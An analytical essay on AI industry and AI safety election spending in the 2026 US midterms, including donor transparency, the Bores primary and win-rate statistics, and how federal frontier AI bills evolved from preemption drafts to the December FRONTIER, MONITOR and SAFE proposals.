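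A better reply is that the two kinds of openness have different purposes. An AI developer publishes its test results so that outsiders can judge whether a model might cause a disaster, while a political group names its donors so that voters can see who wants a candidate to win. Someone can consistently think only the first is urgent. Still, the argument for both is that people with power over others should not be the only ones able to check how they use it.

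Donors may also fear retaliation. An OpenAI engineer might not want to be seen opposing the company's president, and OpenAI subpoenaed at least one advocacy group for information about its funders. This fear could justify protecting some employees' names, but it is a weak reason for hiding every large gift, particularly when staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given hundreds of thousands of dollars under their own names.

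Leading the Future is more open about its donors. Its super PACs name the people and companies that fund them, so a voter can trace an attack on Bores back to Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. In April, Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) group sending money to super PACs.

The contrast has limits, because Leading the Future is open about where most of its money comes from but much less open about where it goes. It also funds the nonprofit Build American AI, which almost certainly has other, unnamed donors, and its federal super PACs have sent most of their spending through the two Delaware companies named in the FEC complaint.

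The missing donor names matter more for Public First because of the charge that safety rules serve Anthropic's business. Eth wrote at the launch that potential donors included early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, but the filings don't show whether a gift came from an Anthropic investor. If such investors supplied most of the $15 million, the charge would deserve more weight. If they supplied little of it, Public First could refute part of the charge by publishing its donor list.

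## What the spending did in the 2026 elections

Both networks could call 2026 a success, because campaign money can work in at least four ways:

- It can win a seat, so that a different person votes on AI bills.
- It can change the margin in a race without changing the winner.
- It can deter or reassure other politicians who are deciding whether to back a bill.
- It can raise the salience of AI.

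These effects can work against each other. An industry fund that helps defeat a critic of AI companies affects only one of the House's 435 votes. If its spending also makes AI the main subject of the race, and the winner holds the same views as the loser, the fund may be worse off than if it had stayed out. Just before the year's most expensive AI contest, Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed election tracker, told NPR that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation. She said the committees mainly wanted to send other candidates a message, Michigan Public reported.

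### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

That contest was the Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is nearly certain to win in November. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember, had co-written the RAISE Act and made AI safety central to his campaign. In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress, citing his work on the act. It also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who, in its view, played political games with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The network was openly trying to deter other politicians from doing what Bores had done.

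The attack ads gave voters other reasons to reject Bores. Some focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars, mainly because they include different committees.

| Total | Against Bores | For Bores | Committees included |
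|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million (Sledge) | About $8.1 million | About $13.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |
| About $23 million (Stan) | $8.1 million | About $15 million | The same two networks, with a higher figure for Public First |
| More than $26 million (Politico) | $8 million | More than $18 million | Both networks, plus other super PACs that want strict AI rules |
| $27 million (Fortune) | $8 million | $19 million | The same wider group |

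Sledge gives only the total, which equals Stan's figure for Leading the Future plus Citation Needed's figure for Public First. The wider counts also include committees such as DREAM NYC. The sources also give different figures for Public First's share, from $12 million to $15 million. Timing may explain some of that gap, because Politico published its count in the week of the vote.

All four totals leave out Michael Bloomberg's spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the former mayor put $10 million behind another candidate, Assemblymember Micah Lasher. With his money included, about $19 million went to help Bores and about $18 million to beat him or elect Lasher. Accounts that compare only the AI committees make it look as if Bores had a two-to-one spending advantage, which he probably didn't.

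Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second of five with about 35 percent. AI companies had spent nothing significant on Lasher, but he was not an ally of Leading the Future. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

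### What each side made of the result

Brad Carson of Public First called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory", because the race had shown how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Bores himself said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

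Leading the Future had done what it promised in November but did not celebrate. Its election-night statement did not name Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on this scale. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores, given Lasher's position on data centres.

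Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was unimpressed by the advocates' account. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. His group had opposed California's SB 53, so he was not neutral either. But he also told Fortune that Public First had wanted to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation and could not, and he is plainly right about that.

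The vote count fits nearly all of these readings. For example, if Bores would have won 25 percent without any AI money, friendly ads might have added 14 points, attacks might have taken away 6, and sympathy over the attacks might have restored 2, for a total of 35 percent. Leading the Future would then have hurt him by a net 4 points, about the margin of his defeat. But he would also have reached 35 percent if friendly ads had added 4 points, attacks had taken away none, and sympathy had added 6, in which case Leading the Future would have helped him by 6 points.

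Bores's early polls do not show which of these cases is true. Little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn their names, and $19 million of friendly advertising would have made Bores's name familiar to many voters. Lasher was also the favourite from the start, according to Rogelberg. Polling the same voters before and after the ads ran, in a district where some of them saw none, would provide far better evidence than the election result.

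The evidence on deterrence is a little clearer. Bores's defeat suggested that an attack could hurt a candidate, but the network seemed reluctant to launch another. Public First's spending also showed that a targeted candidate could expect substantial help. An ambitious state legislator in Ohio or Illinois might reasonably have felt safer after June than in November.

But politicians had other reasons to feel safer by then. The White House had become more interested since November in regulating the most powerful models, and OpenAI had begun to support stricter rules. Leading the Future may have softened its tone for the same reasons, regardless of what happened in Manhattan.

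### The other primaries

Leading the Future did better when it avoided a fight. Three Republicans it had backed won their nominations on the first night of the primaries in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober won in Texas and Laurie Buckhout won in North Carolina. The network spent at least $500,000 supporting each of them.

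Public First's results that night were mixed. It had spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, who finished only about 1,000 votes ahead. Three candidates it supported in Texas, two Republicans and a Democrat, went to runoffs.

By June, Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by KERA News (2026). Many of the recipients were already likely to win. Kovacevich pointed out that AI committees usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. In the Bronx, for example, the Democratic congressman Ritchie Torres received more than $1 million from groups that promote the AI industry.

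A state race in Utah is some evidence against deterrence. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money throughout his state senate campaign, Axios reported, and won the Republican primary on the same day that Bores lost. The administration's disapproval might have been expected to hurt most in a Republican primary, but one local victory cannot show that defiance is safe everywhere.

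### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to figures from White's tracker that Stan reported. Most of this went to the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

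The network may have learned from the Bores race that its help was unwelcome. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". But the network could also have planned from the beginning to spend on safe seats, which suit a donor who wants grateful lawmakers more than a change in who holds power.

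It spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race. Darline Graham, a Republican, had filled the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. She said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com, and an outside group ran an ad claiming that data centres were funding Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. A late October poll had the two tied at 48 percent, in a state that Republicans normally win easily (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

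Andrews won, although two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham by Stan's count. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on a primary runoff. The race is at least a clear case of opponents using the money itself as an argument, which rarely happened with crypto money in 2024.

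Public First also had losses in November. It had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favour. It did better in Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts held his seat, and in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who campaigned for AI regulation. Carson had said in June that he would welcome another expensive fight there.

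Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost.

Other committees did no better with Republicans. Alliance for a Better Future, which White calls a conservative AI group, spent a little over $2 million in total on Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all four of whom lost. Its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

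### How a win rate misleads

Suppose a fund gives $50,000 to each of 90 incumbents in safe seats, spends $10 million in each of ten close races, and loses all ten. It can advertise a 90 percent success rate, although about 96 percent of its money went to races it lost.

The crypto network Fairshake did something like this in 2026. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided its races by how close they were expected to be:

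| Fairshake's races | Winners backed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100 percent |
| The race was competitive | 10 of 18 | 56 percent |
| Both together | 84 of 92 | 91 percent |

White's two groups of races add up to one fewer than Fairshake's own total. We can't tell from the 74 safe races whether the money worked, because those candidates would almost certainly have won without it. Fairshake's candidates won only slightly more than half of the competitive races, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

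A coin toss is also an imperfect benchmark, because a fund that backs underdogs might lose most of its races and still help a few candidates win who would otherwise have lost. A better measure would compare each result with a forecast made before the fund spent any money on the race.

The AI networks entered far fewer close races than Fairshake did. The table covers the Manhattan primary and the competitive November contests for which White mentions either network, even if that network spent its money in the primary.

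| Network | Race | What it paid for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | New York 12 | $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost the primary |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Graham (R) | She lost in November |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in the primary | She won the primary and lost in November |
| Public First | New York 12 | $13.2 million for Bores (D) | He lost the primary |
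| Public First | Alabama 2 | $960,000 for Marques (R) in the primary | He lost in November |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Ricketts (R) in the primary | He won in November |
| Public First | Colorado 8 | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Evans lost in November |

Leading the Future got the final outcome it wanted in one of these three races, and Public First did in two of four. With so few races, the difference could easily be luck. Measured by money, Leading the Future did better, because Public First spent by far the most on a candidate who lost, and Leading the Future spent the most on opposing that same candidate. But the candidate elected to Congress in that race had co-sponsored the law whose supporters Leading the Future had wanted to punish.

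A tally of primaries would count Buckhout among Leading the Future's three wins on its first primary night, but Buckhout lost the general election. Axios had written in March that the three Republican primary winners were in seats red enough to all but guarantee them places in Congress. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and the Democrat Don Davis kept the seat.

White's combined totals for crypto and AI are a poor guide to AI spending alone. By her count, the two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive general election races called by the next morning. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which returned Sherrod Brown to Washington. In her tracker's *Election results*, an election-night snapshot, 72 percent of the two industries' primary money in the seats it covered had gone to the winning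 side. That figure also combines spending on favourites with spending on candidates who were at real risk of losing.

### The swing to the Democrats

Party explains the November results in the table better than AI policy does. Three of the four Republicans the networks supported lost, as did the one Republican Public First opposed. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in Texas and Kansas, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats.

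A swing that large would have defeated many Republicans whatever the AI committees did. In Texas, White lists crypto money but no AI money behind the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, who lost to James Talarico. Estimating the effect of Leading the Future's support for Graham would require comparing her with similar Republicans who received none. If those candidates ran 12 points behind their party's usual margin and Graham ran 16 points behind, only the four-point difference would need explaining. Her opponent's skill, her short time in office and the data centre attacks could all have contributed to that difference, and it might have been larger without the $4 million in supportive ads.

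The national result is no better as evidence of whether Public First's spending worked. Rutinel's victory in Colorado is consistent with an effective campaign against Evans, but Democrats also unseated Republicans in places where Public First spent nothing.

### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what people think, because voters could answer the question without choosing a party. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and those in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. All seven measures in Illinois also went against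 the developers.

The 41 places were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already angry about a project or expect one. But polls suggest opposition is widespread. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own area, and 71 percent of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

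Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists voters' reasons as energy bills, land use and the local economy, which had little to do with the dangers that most concern AI safety advocates. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that in Texas, Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group estimates costs nearly $3.3 billion, and that Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium.

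*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. That is plausible for South Carolina and for Ohio, where Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". It is harder to say how many votes the issue moved, because the same candidates also campaigned on the cost of living and the war with Iran. Campaigning on the issue did not always work. In Utah's June primary, the Republican congressman Blake Moore, who had declined to oppose a proposed data centre, defeated a challenger who had made the project central to her campaign.

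Campaigns connected the money to data centres, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group linked to Guardrails Alliance, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). The group campaigns against such money, so it had an interest in that answer. The question also told people where the money came from, which most voters never learn, although Andrews and her allies spent months telling voters in South Carolina.

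### Eth's six predictions

Daniel Eth's six reasons for thinking that Public First could match Leading the Future with less money did not fare equally well.

His claim that voters want AI regulated has held up best. Lasher and Bores, who both supported the RAISE Act, together won about 74 percent of the vote, and even Leading the Future was talking about guardrails by the end of the primary. Manhattan Democrats are unrepresentative, but a September CNN poll also found that more than 75 percent of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI.

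Eth also expected a rival fund to surprise politicians more than an industry fund would. Evidence from New York partly supports him. Calvin said Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that few politicians feared. Calvin works for an advocacy group, but the anonymous account of the network's plans and the network's caution in the autumn both support his view.

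The prediction that spending on both sides would raise AI's salience is only partly confirmed. In a Blue Rose Research survey of over 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited, AI rose in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Most of those voters lived far from any large AI campaign, so data centres and worries about jobs may explain the rise better than the committees' spending does. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The Manhattan race got AI into the news, but showing that residents cared more as a result would require a comparison with similar districts.

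The 2026 results offer little evidence for or against Eth's view that the first dollars spent in a race have the most effect. Public First lost after spending $13.2 million on Bores and won after spending $600,000 against Evans. Those results fit that view, but the Bores race was a primary between two Democrats and the Evans race was a general election in a Democratic year, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of each dollar.

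The record shows only politicians' public positions, so it can't establish whether most of them privately agree with their voters. Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centres from one, the most sceptical, to five, the most favourable. Rouhandeh reported that Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' public positions therefore differ on the aspect of AI where voters' opinions seem clearest. Some Republicans may privately agree with voters, but others appear to believe in the data-centre build-out.

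Eth also predicted that Leading the Future would waste effort on side issues. It did get drawn into the data centre dispute in South Carolina, though Andrews made data centres central to that race.

### Altman's verdict and OpenAI's distance

In an October interview with Politico, a month before the vote, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reported. According to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), Altman did not think political spending would improve how people felt about the technology, and said the industry had to address what really worried them. He was therefore judging the money by its effect on public opinion, not by whether it won seats or frightened legislators.

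In the same interview he tried to separate OpenAI from the Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future. This shift had been visible since OpenAI's 1 June statement on political advocacy. Carson claimed in June that pressure from Public First's super PACs had caused it. Another possible cause is the revolt by OpenAI's staff over Greg Brockman's gifts. OpenAI was also moving towards Anthropic's position on safety rules, which made an alliance with Leading the Future awkward regardless of the elections.

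Altman had an obvious interest in disowning an unpopular campaign that journalists kept linking to his company. But his admission is still significant because it went against the interests of his colleague Brockman, one of the network's largest donors.

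## What the spending did to AI law

In early December 2026, three serious bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A year earlier, the White House had been trying to get rid of those state laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in between, but the order of events supports only a small part of the claim that this spending, or the backlash against it, caused the change.

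### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require toy makers to report every injury within three days, and a toy industry fund starts spending on elections. The fund could affect the law in four ways, each of which would leave very different evidence.

| Influence | What happens to the toy bill | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Changing votes | A member who had promised to vote yes votes no | The roll call, compared with the member's earlier statements |
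| Changing the text | The deadline grows from three days to 30 | Successive drafts, and letters asking for the change |
| Keeping the bill off the agenda | The committee chair never schedules it | A gap in the calendar, and perhaps the memories of staff |
| Changing what lawmakers dare to say | Members stop talking about toy safety | Fewer speeches and press releases, plus private accounts that are often anonymous |

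The least visible kinds of influence may matter most, since a fund that keeps a bill off the agenda doesn't need to change any votes. Even a clear change to a bill doesn't prove that money caused it. The deadline might have been extended to 30 days because hospitals said they could not confirm injuries any faster.

### Preemption before the 2026 campaign

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the House passed it. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants, so states that wanted the money would have to comply.

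Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) called the ban a priority for giant technology companies. Common Sense Media organized the opposition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

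Neither AI election network existed yet. Leading the Future launched the following month, so its spending could not have influenced the vote, though the vote may have been one reason for the spending.

The White House next tried to put the ban into the annual defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, by the Massachusetts Democrat Trahan (2026). In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* reports that state lawmakers of both parties condemned the plan.

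By then election spending was at least a threat. Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in funding, and its offshoot Build American AI was preparing advertisements favouring federal over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Public First announced itself that November. Congress still left the ban out of the defence bill. The industry had a large fund but had not yet defeated any candidate with it, which may have made the threat easier to ignore.

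In December, Trump turned to an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and, in Trahan's account, told the Justice Department to go after states that had passed their own AI protections. A president can sign an order without a vote in Congress, so attack ads against lawmakers had little bearing on it. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would still take a bipartisan compromise.

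New York's RAISE Act is the early AI bill whose text election money could most plausibly have changed. In November 2025, Leading the Future pledged to defeat the act's co-author, Alex Bores, and one of the network's super PACs soon ran an ad attacking the act as part of a patchwork of state rules. Governor Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to narrow it.

The spending may not have narrowed the act, despite the suspicious timing. The network was attacking Bores, but Hochul had to sign the act, and AI companies could lobby her directly without a super PAC. The narrower act borrowed California's revenue test, and Hochul would have made the same change if she had simply wanted the two states' rules to match. Drafts and letters from her office would show who asked for each amendment and whether anyone mentioned the election.

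### The Great American AI Act

A fight began on 4 June 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte was the leading supporter of preemption in the House. Trahan had opposed it, and advocacy groups had counted her as an ally.

Their 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, into law. In return, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned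 that the freeze could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

The federal duties were substantial. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft broader than the California and New York laws in some respects. For example, a catastrophic risk did not have to involve a single incident, and an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it harmed nobody. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not include models that deceive their developers to escape control in its definition of critical safety incidents.

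Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the country needed a clear national approach and that Congress "can't afford to wait". Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft bill within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported objections from industry groups, labour and civil society, but described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

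Safety groups objected mainly to a mismatch in scope. The strictest federal duties fell on a few very large companies, but the freeze covered state laws on the development of any AI model, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office. Suppose a small company trained a chatbot for children on material that encouraged dieting, and a state wanted to ban the practice. If a court decided that the ban regulated development, the state would have to wait until the freeze ended, even though the new federal duties did not apply to the company.

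Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, ArcaMax reported. He still opposed it, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than no law.

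### The advertisements against Trahan

The campaign against the draft started before it was published. In a letter dated 21 May and published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". ARI announced its advertisements in the week of the draft's release, when Trahan had said only that she was working on a bill. Brad Carson, ARI's president, also co-founded Public First.

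MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, put the purchase of the two ads at six figures. "Protect Our Rights" opened with footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations and said that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan was "taking their side". The other ad played "Amazing Grace" over grim headlines.

The ads told constituents to call Trahan and sign a petition, which MacKenzie says in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* had already gathered over 4,000 signatures. They were issue ads, with no call to vote against her. But as with deterrence spending, every other Democrat could see what had happened to one who bargained over preemption.

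The policy writer Anton Leicht thought this was a mistake. In *The Flood*, he complained that the campaign didn't mention the draft's safety merits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. He wrote that one ad ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children. He worried most about the next politician who cares about dangerous AI but disagrees with the usual coalition about, say, copyright or privacy. That politician might have a useful compromise to offer, but would now expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

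Leicht admitted that he liked the draft, but he conceded to ARI that it would probably have failed anyway. He also thought it was reasonable for the advocates to bet on a better deal later and to rely on a broad alliance against preemption.

Carson's defence was that Congress had other ways to pass AI safeguards "without sweeping away kids' safety, civil rights, and privacy protections at the state level". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) added in its statement on the draft, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, that states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. His defence fits his earlier position that preemption would be acceptable under a comprehensive federal law, if he sincerely thought this one fell short. But the ads came before the text was published, so ARI must have either decided that a freeze on state laws was unacceptable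 whatever Trahan obtained in exchange, or relied on what it had heard about the negotiations.

Opposing the draft was defensible, but the ads described Trahan, its author, unfairly. She had resisted the moratorium and was writing audit requirements for the largest AI companies. The ads left this out, and a viewer would reasonably have concluded that she was working for those companies.

Whether rejecting the deal was wise depends on how likely the deal was to pass. Suppose an advocate values the draft at 6 points and a later law without preemption at 10. If the campaign cut the draft's chance of passing from 10 percent to 5 percent, the advocate lost 0.3 points on average. Raising the later law's chances by three percentage points would make up for that. If the draft had been likely to pass, the same campaign would have risked much more. On Bullock's view, the draft was worth less than zero,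 so nothing was lost by defeating it.

### From the June draft to the December bills

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, had introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the process had taken seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

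| Text | Main safety provisions | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published safety frameworks; audits of the largest developers | Freezes laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Adds licensed outside verifiers and emergency orders to suspend a model | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
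| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Adds embedded access for evaluators and reporting of near misses | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act, December | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Puts government evaluators inside companies; sets binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in force |

The July bill narrowed preemption from AI development in general to three subjects. It explicitly preserved laws protecting minors, laws of general application and state rules for people who deploy or use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those exceptions addressed much of what Carson had said about children and civil rights.

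The summary was less clear about laws already in force. It said the bill barred only "new" state duties, but it also said the clause was aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Some safety provisions also became tougher. The July definition of a critical safety incident included a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, which the June draft had omitted. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. However, harm once again had to occur in a single incident to count as a catastrophe.

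This is the best evidence in the dispute that pressure changed a bill's text. Policy Gradients described the July bill as an answer to the fears about preemption that the June draft had raised. But ARI's ads were only one source of pressure. House Democrats had objected at once, and on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the freeze. ARI helped organize that letter, which probably cost far less than the ads and may have influenced members of Congress more. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) also described opposition from progressives in Trahan's own state. None of this was election spending in the legal sense, and the six-figure ad campaign was far smaller than the $13 million that Public First spent on Bores.

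The July bill also won support that the June draft had lacked. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future was among those who welcomed it, calling it "a serious step forward" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Trahan released a summary of a stricter FRONTIER Act on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. She wrote in December that the bill would let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer failed to control catastrophic risk. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three December proposals.

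Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Outside organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended acts by their models that affect outsiders. This reverses a trend in the states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after California's failed SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability.

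SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It would let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, the government could ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call that delay the draft's biggest problem. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

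### Advocacy, the election or the technology

Between June and December, the bills stopped overriding stronger state laws, and their safety rules became stricter. These two changes may well have different causes.

The election best explains why the bill lost its remaining preemption. In the summer, Trahan needed Republican votes, and Obernolte wanted preemption in return. After Democrats won both chambers, she needed him much less. She published her revised summary 16 days after the election. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. Trahan wrote that transparency requirements like those in the July bill had "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress".

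In that explanation, campaign money played only an indirect role. The AI networks did not cause the national swing to the Democrats. If a few more of their candidates had won or lost, Trahan would still have faced the same choice in November.

New AI capabilities better explain the stricter rules, because the change began well before the election and included people who owed safety advocates nothing. Bullock dates the shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Trump administration, which had dismissed the danger for months, moved towards reviewing models before release. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

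*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were also close to introducing an AI safety bill in September. Rep. Whitesides's office said another proposal in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, was a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They had asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement was itself advocacy, so capabilities and advocacy are not fully separate causes, since frightening models give people a reason to campaign and their campaigns lead to proposals.

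Anthropic's conduct makes it harder to argue that its money bought the December bills. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is under existing law. Many safety advocates criticized the draft. Anthropic, the biggest known donor to Public First Action, therefore wanted less than Congress was already considering, and less than the three bills now propose. The draft also supports the suspicion that Anthropic prefers rules it can comfortably follow.

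The case that advocacy shaped AI law is strongest for the earlier stages. The coalition helped to remove the moratorium before any AI super PAC existed, and it opposed the ban in the defence bill and the freeze in the June draft. If any of these had become law, the December bills would have had no stronger state laws to protect. Trahan now makes this argument, writing that the ban would have erased SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they took effect, although her own June draft could have suspended parts of those laws.

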